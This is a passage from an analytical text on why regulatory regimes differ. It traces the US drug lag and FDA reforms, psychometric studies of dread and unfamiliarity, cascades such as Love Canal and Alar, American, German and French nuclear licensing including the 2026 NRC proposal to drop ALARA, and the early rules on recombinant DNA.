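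The pharmacologist William Wardell could answer Nelson's question. He compared the drugs available in the two countries from 1962 to 1971 and found the United States well behind, a delay that became known as the drug lag. One cause was that a single FDA official could block heart drugs and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. In 1974 the head of the FDA's drugs bureau withdrew its earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing. He called the lag an inevitable result of the legal standards but opposed repealing them.

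The drugs that critics cited included practolol, a British heart drug that affected the lungs less than the American alternative. It later turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. One case cannot settle the argument, but it shows that patients did not necessarily lose out when a drug was available only abroad.

Research strongly suggests that the 1962 amendments reduced the number of new drugs and delayed others. It is much less certain that patients lost overall, because few researchers have tried to measure the amendments' benefits. The right standard for approval probably also differs between diseases. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites an analysis of what chance of approving an ineffective drug should be acceptable to regulators. The best figure for pancreatic cancer was about 24 to 28 per cent,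 compared with the 2.5 per cent they normally allow. The analysis found the normal standard slightly too lenient for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

### How AIDS patients made delay visible

Economists' estimates had little effect on Congress, but AIDS patients had much more because they were identifiable people dying while they waited for drugs. Activists in New York founded the protest group ACT UP in 1987, and in October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The artist David Wojnarowicz wore a jacket with the request that his body be left on the agency's steps if he died of AIDS.

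Ten days later the FDA issued rules for drugs against life-threatening illnesses. Under these rules, the agency gave companies early advice on trials and took into account that very sick patients accept greater risks. Officials had started work on the rules before the demonstration, so the protest was not the only cause. In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit afterwards.

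In terms of the earlier illustration, the activists raised the blame for withholding a good drug. If the public multiplies that blame by *m*, the threshold becomes *mB*/(*mB* + *kH*). If *m* and *k* both equal 5, the threshold returns to 20 per cent.

This remedy works best for patients who know that a drug exists and can organise to demand it. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) reports that from 1980 to 2022, 88 per cent of new antivirals and 85 per cent of new cancer and immune-system drugs received some form of special treatment. Only 35 per cent of new cardiovascular drugs did, although heart disease kills more Americans than cancer does. Activism explains only part of the gap, since many of the faster routes favour illnesses that lack good treatments.

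In the 1990s the activists even lobbied for access to thalidomide, because it seemed to help with severe weight loss and mouth ulcers. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy and required patient registration and pregnancy tests. In 2006 it approved the drug for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

### Drug approval up to 2026

Congress also addressed delays with a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to fund more FDA reviewers and the agency aims to meet deadlines. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues found that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months after 2012. By the 1990s the United States had largely caught up with Europe, and Danzon and Keuffel report that it may since have moved ahead.

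Faster review has made drugs somewhat less safe. The economist Mary Olson estimated in 2004 that it led to at least 60 per cent more reports of serious adverse reactions. Even on assumptions chosen to make the harm look large, though, these reactions cancelled only about 8 per cent of the gain in years of life. Attention moved back towards safety in 2004, when Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and in 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. The pandemic then drew attention back to delay. Casey Mulligan, in *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), calculates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

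Recent policy has mostly favoured speed. A December 2022 law was an exception, because it let the FDA require a company to start its confirmatory trial before receiving accelerated approval. In June 2025 the agency announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, which would cut some reviews from about a year to one or two months. In February 2026 its leaders said that they would normally ask for one main clinical trial, with supporting evidence, instead of the usual two. Neither change removed the need for approval before sale.

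## How dread and unfamiliarity shape the demand for regulation

The Elixir deaths of 1937 moved Congress to act, although years of scattered injuries from slimming drugs had not. Psychologists have tried to explain such differences by studying how people judge risks. Their best-known finding is that people want strict rules for the hazards they dread, which are often not the ones that kill the most people.

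### How psychologists measured perceived risk

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer how much risk is acceptable by looking at the risks society already tolerated. He assumed that trial and error had brought risks and benefits roughly into balance, and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted his assumption, so in 1978 they published a study that asked people directly how much risk they considered acceptable.

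Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), who later repeated the original study, describe its procedure in *What makes risk acceptable?* The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses. They judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the others in proportion. They then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether the harm is delayed, whether scientists understand the risk, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

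Many of these traits go together. Hazards rated as voluntary, for example, also tend to be rated as controllable and well known. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain these overlaps. With two dimensions, a hazard's average rating on a trait is approximately *aU* + *bD*, once the ratings are put on a common scale. *U* and *D* are the hazard's scores for unfamiliarity and dread, and *a* and *b*, called loadings, measure how closely the trait follows each dimension. In the 1978 study, likelihood of killing had a loading of 0.91 on dread. Squaring a loading gives the share of the trait's variation that the dimension accounts for, in this case 83 per cent. Together, the two dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the total variation across the nine traits.

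Researchers name the dimensions found by computer, and the traits grouped under each name have changed somewhat. In 1978, involuntariness and lack of control were grouped mainly with unfamiliarity. Later work, including a 1987 article by Slovic that mapped 81 hazards using 18 traits, grouped lack of control with dread. Dreaded hazards are now usually described as catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and involuntary. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

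### Which hazards people wanted regulated

In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein analysed ratings of the same 30 hazards by 95 lay people (League members and their spouses, students, and members of a business club). The middle column below compares the average ratings of different hazards. The last column compares different people's ratings of each hazard and averages the results across all 30.

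| Trait or judgement | Correlation with perceived risk, between hazards | Correlation with perceived risk, between people |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Catastrophic potential | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Familiarity | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Voluntariness | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Wish to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 |

People wanted the largest reductions in the risks they considered greatest, and those were mostly the risks they dreaded. In a larger set of hazards, the dread dimension also best predicted how strictly people wanted the government to regulate them. Familiarity by itself made almost no difference to perceived risk.

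Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, found much the same when they reanalysed 175 people's ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities. Newness and voluntariness had no clear effect once they allowed for other traits, such as a threat to future generations. People rated hazards as riskier if they expected them to kill more people, but did not dread them more. If so, an industry could make its technology much safer without making people dread it less. People also gave lower risk ratings to things they enjoyed, even though they rated risks and benefits separately.

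Nuclear power had the worst profile in *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979), scoring at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people could estimate annual deaths fairly well, but they also considered how bad a disaster might be. Almost 40 per cent of them expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year.

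Survey respondents rated gene technology, like nuclear power, as both dreaded and unfamiliar. The survey questions covered DNA technology in general, because genetically modified crops were not yet on sale. The surveys also predate social media and cryptocurrency.

Prescription drugs are harder to fit into the theory. People regarded antibiotics as unfamiliar but not dreadful, and League members ranked them twenty-eighth out of 30 for risk. Yet drugs need approval before sale, unlike most of the more frightening items on the list. One explanation is that people were judging drugs that the FDA had already approved, under a law that had required evidence of safety for forty years. The researchers asked how much safer each activity should become, so the answers measure demand for further safety, and a technology with strict rules that people trust could easily score low.

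### Why small accidents can cause great alarm

Unfamiliarity seems to matter more after an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. In one, a bus skidded on ice and killed 27 people. In another, a nuclear reactor partly melted down and killed one. The women's ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths, but how worried they would feel and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repetition depended more on whether the accident revealed something new about the danger. A meltdown suggests that engineers may not understand their reactors, while skidding on ice is already a familiar danger of bus travel.

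In a second study, 78 students rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. The average ratings for 30 hazards correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined. This might be why the Elixir deaths had such an effect, since they showed that any company could legally sell an untested poison.

### How private worry becomes political pressure

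Millions of people may worry about a hazard without any politician hearing about it. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how such worry can spread and grow through a process they call an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Someone who knows little about a risk also takes other people's alarm as evidence. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Each public expression of fear therefore makes the danger seem more plausible to the next person, who hears less of the evidence against it because doubters are silent.

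*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) offers a broader framework, borrowed from communications theory. News of a hazard passes through scientists, journalists, activists, officials and friends, each of whom may strengthen or weaken the message. The public's response then has further effects, such as lower property values, lawsuits and new regulation. The same process can make people worry too little, and the paper gives indoor radon and smoking as examples.

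Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is Kuran and Sunstein's most detailed example. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal, and the local government later allowed houses and a school on and around the site. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Local newspapers reported residents' fears of black sludge and burned children. Tests found carcinogens in basements at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening.

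In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a housewife who had read the newspaper stories, began taking a petition door to door. Neighbours compared air readings and illnesses, and became more afraid as they talked. The health department tried to reassure them with figures, without explaining what the figures meant. Better explanations might not have helped much. In an experiment reported in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011), people who had read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in water were willing to pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger.

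Official action then added to the alarm. In August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave, and the other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families. President Carter declared a federal emergency. When some scientists said others were exaggerating the danger, residents and activists accused doubters of joining a cover-up.

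In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a leaked study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The EPA's reviewers had not yet examined the study, and scientists later rejected it as flawed. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. In polls, 80 per cent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Before the end of the year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up such sites.

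The EPA had started drafting such a law before the publicity of 1978, and public alarm then gave the proposal the support it needed, as it had with the drug laws. A cascade can increase pressure for a law without determining what kind of law passes. Superfund was not especially precautionary, since it paid for cleaning up old waste and did not require approval of new chemicals.

Kuran and Sunstein regard the response to Love Canal as a costly mistake, because follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among residents. Kasperson and colleagues would object to calling the response a distortion, since they reject the idea of a "true" risk separate from how society experiences it. Their approach has the advantage of accounting for what people care about besides deaths, but it makes it hard to say when a government has overreacted. They also concede that their framework is not yet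 a theory that predicts which risks will cause alarm.

The alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, came closer to producing precautionary rules. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the television programme *60 Minutes* publicised the claim. The EPA's estimate was one in 111,000, but by the time it announced this, shops and schools had removed apples and sales had collapsed. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States, and the EPA said it would seek changes in the law to make it easier to ban suspected carcinogens.

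### How much the ratings explain

The most persistent critic of the psychometric method is the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he says it explains only about 20 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. Gregory and Mendelsohn explained about 80 per cent using average ratings.

Both figures can be right. Suppose half the variance in people's ratings comes from shared views of each hazard and half from unrelated personal differences, and the shared views of dread and of risk correlate at 0.9. Averaging over many people removes nearly all the personal differences, so average dread explains 0.9², or 81 per cent, of the variance in average perceived risk. In the raw ratings, the correlation is only 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so dread explains about 20 per cent. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) confirms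 that averaging inflates these relationships. It also points out that most studies of individual ratings addressed a different question, because they compared people instead of hazards.

The table above shows that dread explains well why people in general consider nuclear power riskier than bicycles. It does not explain well why one person considers nuclear power riskier than a neighbour does. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports better results for individuals than earlier researchers had expected, so the weakness may be partly due to the methods used. Average ratings across people seem more useful for comparing how governments treat different technologies. They are less useful when a small group drives events, as a few hundred families did at Love Canal.

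Sjöberg's other criticism is that the standard list of traits omits "unnatural risk", a factor that improved the model considerably when added. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, likewise argues that whether people accept a technology depends in important part on whether they see it as tampering with nature. This could matter for gene technology in particular.

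The two dimensions have held up well. Weber and Ancker (2010), in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe*, list studies that found them in eight other countries or territories, including Hungary, Japan and the Soviet Union. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber gave the original 30 items to 75 American adults recruited online. They found the same two dimensions, and dread accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in the traits, up from 21 per cent. People ranked the risks in much the same order as in 1978. Nuclear power still scored highest on dread but had become much more familiar.

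The link between perceived risk and the wish to reduce it was much weaker in 2013 than in 1978. The correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.19 among participants who had rated risks and from 0.75 to 0.25 among those who had rated benefits, and neither 2013 figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but on average wanted almost no reduction in the risk.

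This counts against the theory, which relies on that link to connect fear to a demand for rules. Perhaps people had come to accept risks that governments had already reduced. But the 2013 answers also look strange, because people who had rated risks apparently wanted skiing to become twelve times safer. This suggests that some of them misunderstood the question or gave extreme answers. Settling the matter would require a larger study, preferably one that includes newer technologies.

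### Whether public opinion changes the law

None of these surveys measured what governments did. The best evidence on that is the comparison of nine British regimes described earlier, in which public opinion best explained how strict the standards were. Kuran and Sunstein describe how rumours of terrorism after the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800 led the US government to adopt security measures costing taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, despite signs that officials did not believe the rumours. But they chose their cases to illustrate cascades, so the cases cannot show how often public alarm fails to produce a law.

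Handguns are a clear example of high perceived risk failing to produce strict regulation. All three lay groups in the early surveys ranked them among the three riskiest items, yet American gun laws remained looser than European ones. Many gun owners value their guns and oppose restrictions, and an average risk rating does not measure how strongly each side feels or how well it is organised.

Dread and unfamiliarity also don't easily explain how gene technology is regulated. Americans in the early surveys rated it similarly to nuclear power, but the United States later regulated genetically modified crops less strictly than Europe did. Weber and Ancker point out that calling modified food "unnatural" doesn't explain why Europeans should mind it more than Americans. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, suggests that nations fear different things partly because different examples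 come to mind. For example, after the SARS outbreak in Toronto and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Canadians worried more about SARS than about terrorism, while Americans worried more about terrorism.

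## Why nuclear power was licensed from the start and its standards kept tightening

Congress made licences compulsory for American reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station opened and 25 years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Dread of accidents therefore can't explain the requirement, even though nuclear power was the most dreaded hazard in surveys from the 1970s. Public fear matters more in explaining why the standards for getting a licence later rose for about two decades.

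### From weapons monopoly to licensed business

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of the wartime bomb programme. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb or a reactor, and private companies could not own reactors. By 1954 Congress wanted American firms to build power stations, partly because it feared the country would fall behind the Soviet Union and Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors if the AEC licensed them, but the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years.

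Licensing therefore loosened the rules for nuclear firms, which moved from a ban (step 5 on the precaution scale) to approval before use (step 4). No existing business had anything to lose from the new rule, whereas drug makers had sold their products freely for decades and fought to keep doing so.

The rule was also easy to enforce. Each plant was a control point, a place where a regulator can stop a technology before it spreads. A power reactor can't be built in secret, and in the 1950s companies needed the government's help to fuel one. A company also needed a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, so the AEC could refuse at either stage.

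At first the AEC seldom used this power strictly, because it also had to promote nuclear energy. In 1956 its own safety advisers doubted that a reactor planned near Detroit could operate safely there. The AEC issued the construction permit anyway and withheld the advisers' report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards into law and requiring public hearings on licence applications even when nobody objected. The hearing requirement still applies to construction permits, as the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) explains.

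The same 1957 law, the Price-Anderson Act, capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. Private insurers would cover only $60 million, so the government promised the other $500 million. Manufacturers had warned that they would not build reactors without such protection. In a study published that year, the AEC estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage, more than twelve times the cap. Because the cap weakened the threat of lawsuits, preventing a catastrophe depended mainly on licensing.

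### How the supportive circle broke up

For some fifteen years, the people who decided nuclear policy nearly all favoured nuclear power. They worked at the AEC, the manufacturers, the electricity companies and a single powerful committee of Congress. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). It lasts as long as the subject has a good public image and sympathetic institutions control the decisions. Once critics damage the image, other institutions take an interest, and each gives the critics a new place to argue their case.

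Baumgartner and Jones traced this process by classifying magazine articles and congressional hearings over several decades. Press coverage turned from mostly favourable to mostly critical around the end of the 1960s, and committees with no loyalty to the industry began holding hearings. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC could not exclude environmental issues from its mandatory licensing hearings. According to the NRC, the AEC then required the official presiding over each hearing to weigh a plant's costs against its benefits and consider alternatives.

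In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held long hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool an overheating reactor, and some of its own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving the job of promoting nuclear power to what later became the Energy Department and the job of licensing it to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Like the FDA, the NRC could expect to be blamed more for a disaster than for delaying approvals.

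The rules probably became stricter for technical as well as political reasons. Utilities were ordering reactors of about 200 megawatts in the early 1960s and 1,000 megawatts a few years later. Safety experts realised that a molten core of that size might break through the building meant to contain it. Some tightening would have made sense even if the old circle had stayed in charge.

### Radiation rules without a fixed stopping point

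Radiation protection standards can tighten without a new law. Since the 1950s regulators have relied on the linear no-threshold model, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*. Under this model, a person's added risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, so halving the dose halves the added risk, and any dose above zero carries some risk.

If every dose of radiation does some harm, a dose limit cannot separate safe exposures from dangerous ones. American regulators therefore introduced a second rule in 1971, which now requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are well under the limit. The annual limit is 5 rem (a unit of dose) for a radiation worker and 0.1 rem for a member of the public.

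Suppose 20 workers each receive 0.2 rem a year, for a total of 4 person-rem. A shield that halves their exposure saves 2 person-rem a year. The NRC values a person-rem at $5,200, which is roughly $9 million per life multiplied by a risk of 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, so the shield is worth $10,400 a year. A second shield that halves the remaining dose is worth $5,200 a year, and a third is worth $2,600. Under the no-threshold model, the benefit of another shield never reaches zero.

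ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable," sets no fixed dose at which reductions can stop. An operator who compares costs with benefits will stop when the next shield costs more than it is worth, and that point moves to a lower dose whenever shielding gets cheaper. An inspector who asks only whether a lower dose is possible will never find a reason to stop. If ALARA became too strict, the cause was more likely the way inspectors and operators applied it than the dollar value the NRC assigns to avoiding one person-rem of exposure. The NRC used $1,000 in 1975, and inflation accounts for nearly all of the increase since then.

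For years the NRC denied that it demanded the lowest possible dose. In 2015 it received petitions to abandon both the no-threshold model and ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). It rejected them, saying that operators need only take reasonable measures, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) recounts.

Rules about accidents also had no natural stopping point, because engineers can always imagine another chain of failures. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the cables that controlled much of the safety equipment. The NRC responded with new fire rules. The agency often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to redesign the plants and sometimes tear out finished work.

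### How much regulation raised costs

American nuclear plants that opened around 1970 took about five years to build, while many that opened in the late 1980s took more than ten and cost several times as much after inflation. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, blamed regulation in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). He reported that new requirements during the 1970s increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent and the length of piping by 50 per cent. He concluded that tightening rules had quadrupled costs, apart from inflation. The materials figures are useful evidence of regulation's effect, but the quadrupling also includes any money builders wasted through bad management.

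*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks the costs down by item and finds that "soft" factors such as labour supervision caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. The disagreement with Cohen is smaller than it seems, because regulation can itself raise soft costs. Engineers have to supervise the rework when a rule changes, and crews sit idle until an inspection is done.

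*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose far more slowly in France than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. France and South Korea also license reactors, so licensing alone does not make costs soar. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that the comparison left out interest during construction, which is a large part of the cost of a delayed plant, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Grubler had earlier found that French costs rose too, even though a single state-owned utility built standard designs.

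Regulation probably made American plants much more expensive, particularly when the rules changed during construction. Nobody has convincingly separated its effect on cost from the effects of poor management, high interest rates and designing each plant from scratch.

### Whether Three Mile Island ended reactor orders

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held. The NRC estimated that about two million people nearby received an average dose of about 0.001 rem, a hundredth of today's annual limit for the public.

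US orders for nuclear plants had fallen sharply before the Three Mile Island accident, although many people believe the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants in the country. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only 13 in the four years from 1975 to 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that about 40 per cent of all American cancellations came before the accident. Demand for electricity had grown by around 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973. Its growth then slowed sharply, just as plants were becoming slower and more expensive to build.

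The accident did make things worse for plants already under construction. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and then required better control rooms, more training for operators and evacuation plans agreed with local authorities. The evacuation requirement gave opponents a veto in at least one case. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion, but the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the plant closed without ever selling power commercially.

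Three Mile Island only partly fits the theory of triggering events. It led to stricter rules, as the theory predicts, but the industry had already lost most of its customers by then.

### Why Germany banned reactors and France kept them

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread fallout across Europe. In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany and France already licensed every nuclear plant when these disasters happened. Germany later banned nuclear power, while France stayed at step 4.

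France and West Germany had diverged before Chernobyl. After the oil crisis, the French government launched a huge building programme through its state-owned utility. By 1986 nuclear plants produced about 70 per cent of French electricity, compared with about 30 per cent in West Germany, which had plenty of coal. West German opponents also had more ways to obstruct a plant. Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in four democracies in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) and found that both governments were largely closed to protesters, but that West German courts and state governments could delay a project, while the French state could usually push one through.

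Germany's electoral system also mattered. Proportional representation had brought the Green party, founded partly to oppose nuclear power, into parliament in 1983. Within months of Chernobyl, the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power when they governed, called for closing every plant within ten years. They could do little in opposition, but they took office with the Greens in 1998. In 2002, sixteen years after the accident, their coalition passed a law that banned new plants and limited the lives of existing ones.

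Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants in 2010 but reversed the decision within days of the Fukushima accident, shortly before an important state election. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. After Fukushima, French regulators ordered utilities to install emergency generators and water supplies that could survive extreme floods and earthquakes. A 2015 law called for reducing nuclear power to half of French electricity, but parliament abandoned that target in 2023, and the government now plans new reactors.

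### How the United States began to loosen the rules

American rules have loosened since 2024, with support from both parties. The ADVANCE Act, which the Senate passed 88 to 2 that year, directed the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and avoid limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its regulations, and the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes the revision as covering all of them.

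*As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) attributes this change to surging demand for electricity, much of it from AI data centres. No disaster prompted it. Delay had always had drawbacks, but for decades there were few buyers to complain about them.

One of the largest changes began before the order, with a 2019 law that required the NRC to write licensing rules for any type of reactor. The old rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other designs had to request exemptions. The NRC finished the new rules, called Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, from a think tank that favours the change, notes that only two reactors had started operating in nearly 40 years under the previous process. That record reflects weak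 demand and high construction costs as well as licensing.

Several other rules undo steps in the earlier tightening:

- In April 2026 the NRC deleted the environmental findings that the AEC had added to mandatory hearings after Calvert Cliffs.
- In October it set deadlines for hearings in which someone contests a licence. These had often taken years, and most should now take about one, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
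- The same month it let applicants rely on test data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy Department or the military, though Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) notes that they must still prove compliance.
- In November it announced that the safety committee Congress had strengthened in 1957 would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports.

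None of these moves nuclear power down the precaution scale, because a company must still satisfy the NRC before it can run a reactor.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

The most disputed change concerns radiation. The executive order said that the no-threshold model and ALARA lacked a sound scientific basis, and it directed the NRC to reconsider both. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model and the annual dose limits but remove ALARA. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports the agency's view that the model "continues to be the most appropriate" basis for protection and that no alternative is ready.

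The NRC would replace ALARA with specific precautions at specific doses. Workers expected to receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, and those above 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. Below the 5 rem limit, an operator could decline to add protection by showing that it cost too much. An example of a reasonable threshold is $5,200 per person-rem. A worker could also receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year average stayed below the limit.

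The NRC argues that people have come to read ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") as "as low as possible". Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said designers of new reactors face a "moving target" when they decide how much shielding to install (Nuclear News, *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*, 2026). The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had made a similar complaint. It supports weighing the costs of reducing a dose against the benefits, but says operators in practice often just minimise the dose. A fixed threshold would solve this problem, and designers would know in advance what they had to build.

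Critics reply that the NRC has accepted the science but rejected its implications. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) warns that companies would save money on shielding and expose workers and neighbours to more radiation. Two large ongoing studies of radiation workers have so far found that the risk of some cancers rises in line with dose even at low levels.

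A regulator can consistently keep the model and drop ALARA if it accepts that small doses carry some risk but decides that reducing them costs too much. But protection would then depend more on the dose limits, which may be too loose for that. By the NRC's own risk figure, a year at the 5 rem limit for workers adds about 3 in 1,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The NRC says it set the limit in 1991 so that radiation workers would face roughly the same risk of death as workers in other industries. The international recommendations behind the limit assumed average doses of about a tenth of it, and ALARA helped keep doses that low. The EU's limit for workers is now 2 rem a year, averaged over five years in some cases.

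The proposal would also raise the level for radioactive releases into the environment from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC estimates that 70 years of exposure at the new level would add a 9 in 10,000 risk of fatal cancer, compared with 4 in 10,000 at the current level.

The expected savings are small. The NRC estimates that the whole industry, including hospitals and other users of radioactive material, would save $9.53 million a year, which is at most about $100,000 per operating reactor. Amir Bahadori, a radiation protection specialist at Kansas State University who thinks people have misread ALARA, told Nuclear News that the savings could vanish if workers demanded higher pay for higher doses. He added that today's low release limits make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbours. But the estimate may miss the main benefit if clearer rules allow cheaper designs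 for reactors not yet built.

Nicole Martinez, a specialist at Clemson University, supports the new approach but would give workers individual monitors starting at 0.1 rem. She also doubts that the NRC can justify letting workers exceed the annual limit without tracking their lifetime dose.

The rule does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. The order's deadline for the revision was 23 November, and in March the NRC said it was on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September the NRC had moved the planned date for the final radiation rule to 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until the NRC publishes that rule, ALARA still binds its licensees. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA for its own facilities in 2025,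 without public consultation.

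## Why genetically modified crops met two different regimes

American farmers began planting genetically modified maize and soybeans on a large scale in 1996, and a decade later these made up most of both crops. One of these maize varieties, MON 810, has had EU approval since 1998, but most member states forbid farmers to grow it. Because the seed is the same in both places, its physical properties explain little of the difference in the rules.

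### Asilomar and the laboratory rules

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them were the first to ask for restrictions. In 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments because altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the estimated danger.

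The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines required sealed laboratories for the riskiest permitted experiments and prohibited releasing altered organisms outdoors. They bound only researchers who took federal money, though companies generally followed them too. Because the guidelines were not a statute, the NIH could relax them as researchers gained experience, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

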